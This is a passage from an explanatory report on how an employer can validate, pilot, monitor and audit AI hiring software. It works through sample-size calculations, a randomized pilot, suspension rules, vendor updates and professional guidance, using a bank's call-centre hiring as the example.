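| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.40 | 47 |

The bank hires 200 people a year, so one year's hires are barely enough, and some will leave before it can measure their work. Selection also weakens the correlation the bank can observe. If it shrinks from 0.20 among applicants to 0.15 among the people hired, the bank needs 347 hires.

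A study large enough to detect a correlation can still estimate it imprecisely. If the bank finds a correlation of 0.20 among 194 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.33.

Comparing correlations between groups takes many more people. If the score's correlation with performance is 0.30 for men and only 0.10 for women, the bank needs about 362 men and 362 women to detect the difference, or more than three and a half years of hiring. If the correlations are 0.30 and 0.20, it needs about 1,380 of each. One employer will therefore rarely find out whether a score works equally well for a small group. Selection rates are easier to compare because the data include every applicant, not only those hired. About 370 men and 370 women are enough to detect a gap as large as the old screener's.

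### A randomized pilot

If the silent run goes well, the bank can let the software affect real decisions. It keeps interviewing the 250 people on both lists. It then pairs each applicant chosen only by the software with one chosen only by the recruiters, and tosses a coin to decide which of the two gets an interview. Interviewers and supervisors don't know which method chose each applicant.

If interviewers hire half of these people too, the pilot produces about 75 hires a year from the disputed applicants. Suppose 60% of the recruiters' choices become good agents and 80% of the software's do. To detect that difference, the bank needs about 82 hires chosen by the recruiters and 82 chosen by the software, which takes a little over two years. If the bank split all its applicants at random between the two methods, most hires in both halves would be people both methods would have chosen, so the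 gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 7.5. The bank would then need nearly 1,300 hires, which would take more than six years.

Even the better design can detect only a large improvement. If the gap among disputed applicants is 10 points instead of 20, the bank needs 356 hires of each kind, which would take more than nine years. Using each agent's actual share of solved problems, rather than sorting agents into good and not good, would reduce this to about 215 of each, which would still take nearly six years. The bank should also compare how many people of each kind the interviewers hire. If the interviewers turn down most of the software's choices, the few they hire may do well only because the interview screened out the others.

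If recruiters in the pilot saw the scores and made the choice themselves, Zhao and Wei would want researchers to compare at least four conditions: people alone, people with a prediction, people with a prediction linked to its evidence, and a system that passes uncertain cases to a person. Each extra condition requires more applicants. The voice-interview experiment in the Philippines shows that a firm can run a randomized trial on tens of thousands of applicants, but few employers have that many.

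### When to stop, and what an update changes

After the pilot, the bank still has to monitor the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is dependable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects. The report, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, concludes that agreed methods are only beginning to emerge, so the bank has to write its own rule for when to stop using the system.

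Suppose about 70% of the agents the bank hires with the software turn out well, compared with 60% before. With 50 hires a quarter, the bank could suspend the system whenever fewer than 28 do well. If the true rate is still 70%, this rule gives a false alarm in about 1% of quarters. It detects a fall to 50% about 75% of the time, but a fall to the old level of 60% only 23% of the time. A second rule, to suspend the system if fewer than 130 of a year's 200 hires do well, detects a fall to 60% about 90% of the time and gives a false alarm about once in 20 years if the rate stays at 70%. Because performance data arrives six months late, the bank also checks selection rates and unreadable files every month.

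An update can make the earlier evidence worthless. Coston and colleagues count reliability over time as a minimum condition for using an algorithm, and a system can change because of a new model, a reworded prompt, a different résumé reader or a new cut-off. Vendors may offer reassurance by showing that the new scores closely match the old ones. Suppose the old scores have a correlation of 0.30 with performance and 0.95 with the new scores. The new scores' correlation with performance must then lie within

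0.30 × 0.95 ± √((1 − 0.30²)(1 − 0.95²))

which is anywhere from about −0.01 to 0.58. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of 0.99, the range is still 0.16 to 0.43. The extremes are unlikely, but even close agreement between versions doesn't guarantee that the new one predicts as well.

The bank can run a better test by keeping the résumés and performance records of its recent hires away from the developer and running each new version on them overnight. It should add new hires every year, since the developer learns a little about those records each time the bank rejects a version. The contract needs to require the developer to notify the bank of every change and let it keep the old version until the test is finished.

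### What small employers can do

An employer that hires ten agents a year would need more than 19 years to collect 194 results. Twenty such employers could together collect them in about a year, perhaps through a trade association, but they would have to compare agents within each firm. Otherwise the software could appear to predict performance by recognising which firm an applicant had applied to, much as the X-ray network recognised hospitals.

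A small employer can also use evidence from a larger one. The 1978 American Guidelines allow this if workers in both jobs do substantially the same main tasks. The bank's results might apply to an insurer's complaints line if the insurer uses the same version of the software and attracts similar applicants, but they would be poor evidence for telephone sales. The insurer would still have to check its own selection rates and cut-off.

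An employer could also skip the prediction and test applicants on the work itself. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), work samples are among the more valid predictors of job performance, although estimates vary. Medical schools use actors who present the same symptoms to every candidate. An employer could likewise have one person play the same difficult caller for every applicant while two listeners score the call with a checklist. Success at one task only weakly predicts success at another, so three short calls about different problems would be better than one long call. Such a test is justified mainly by its resemblance to the job, which an employer can establish without hundreds of past hires.

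Small employers can also limit what they use AI for. If software drafts the job advertisement or schedules interviews, mistakes are usually easy to see and correct. Using it to decide which applications to read first is riskier, but much less so if someone actually reads them all.

### What an auditor needs

Outsiders can learn a lot without permission, as Rhea and colleagues did by auditing two personality products. But without records of job performance, outsiders can't test whether the scores predict it.

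To check the bank's claim, an auditor needs to run altered résumés through the exact version of the system in use. The auditor also needs the scores and group data of all applicants, including those who dropped out, along with the later performance of those hired. Without the record of failed tests and earlier versions, the auditor can't tell whether the reported result was the best of many tries. Zhao and Wei suggest that a system's documentation should also list its filters, prompts, known weaknesses, rules for human review and procedure for incidents. The vendor will hold some of this and the bank the rest, so the contract between them has to give the auditor access to all of it. The auditor can examine personal records on the bank's computers without taking copies.

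It makes sense for vendors to pay for tests of the product, since one test can serve many customers, and for employers to pay for tests on their own applicants. But an auditor who depends on a vendor for future work has a reason to be lenient. A regulator or trade body could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor, collecting the fee in advance, and having the results published whatever they are. Public bodies can also run some tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a scheme for standardized, independent evaluations of AI models on blind datasets, which make it harder for developers to prepare for the questions. These evaluations would help an employer choose a model, but they can't replace data on the employer's own jobs.

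### Professional and official guidance

Industrial psychologists have long had standards for validating hiring procedures. Their American professional body, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), publishes the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which is also an official statement of the American Psychological Association. In January 2023 SIOP added recommendations on AI-based assessments. As Zhao and Wei summarise them, such assessments should face the same scrutiny as traditional tests for validity, consistency, job relevance, fairness and documentation. A vendor therefore can't excuse missing evidence by saying its product is too new for the old standards.

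Official guidance on AI evaluation is newer and more general. Mukundan and colleagues point out that NIST's voluntary Playbook for managing AI risk already distinguishes several kinds of validity and discusses proxies for qualities such as "hireability" and honesty. The Playbook advises organisations to consult experts in the relevant field and to respond when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

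NIST's draft guide to benchmark tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective but recommends them when time, expertise or money is short. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, is closer to what the bank needs because it offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. NAAIMES (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. An employer that follows it may run a benchmark competently and still not know whether the score justifies rejecting anyone. The psychologists' standards are more useful for that question.

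### Cost, delay and experiments on applicants

The tests with altered résumés are cheap, and the silent run mostly requires the bank to store scores and wait. Employers who object to the cost have a stronger case against hiring 20 low scorers a year to learn about rejected applicants. If 40% of them do well instead of 60%, the bank gets about four fewer good agents a year. That loss is real but small for a system that will reject 1,600 people a year. It would be out of proportion for an employer with ten vacancies, which is a reason to pool studies or use a work sample.

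Delay is a more serious problem. A one-year silent run followed by a two-year pilot, with six months to measure the last hires, takes three and a half years, and the vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. The bank can save time by starting the pilot once the first few hundred silent scores show no obvious faults. It can also use the performance records to test the replacement model. But if the software is as good as the vendor hopes, applicants and callers lose something while they wait, and no study design removes that loss entirely.

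The pilot uses a coin toss to decide whether an applicant gets an interview only where the two methods disagree and nobody yet knows which is right. Some people will object to this, but introducing the software for everyone would also be an experiment on applicants, without a comparison group. The bank should still protect applicants by telling them about the trial, making adjustments for disabled people, and letting anyone ask for a person to review a rejection. Zhao and Wei cite two studies in which a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinion of the organisation. The studies didn't show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate, so the reviewer needs enough time and authority to change the result. These protections won't satisfy an applicant who objects to any use of chance, but the old system may already involve chance, such as which recruiter opens the file.

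Some outcomes also take years to appear. Call-centre work is easier to evaluate than most because agents handle many calls and the results are visible within months. The bank can use its old records to check whether agents who solve more problems in their first six months are still doing better after three years. A company hiring a research director has few past cases and may wait five years to judge each one. It can't collect enough outcomes to justify automatic rejection, so it would do better to rely on structured interviews and samples of work, and to use software only for tasks that someone can check.
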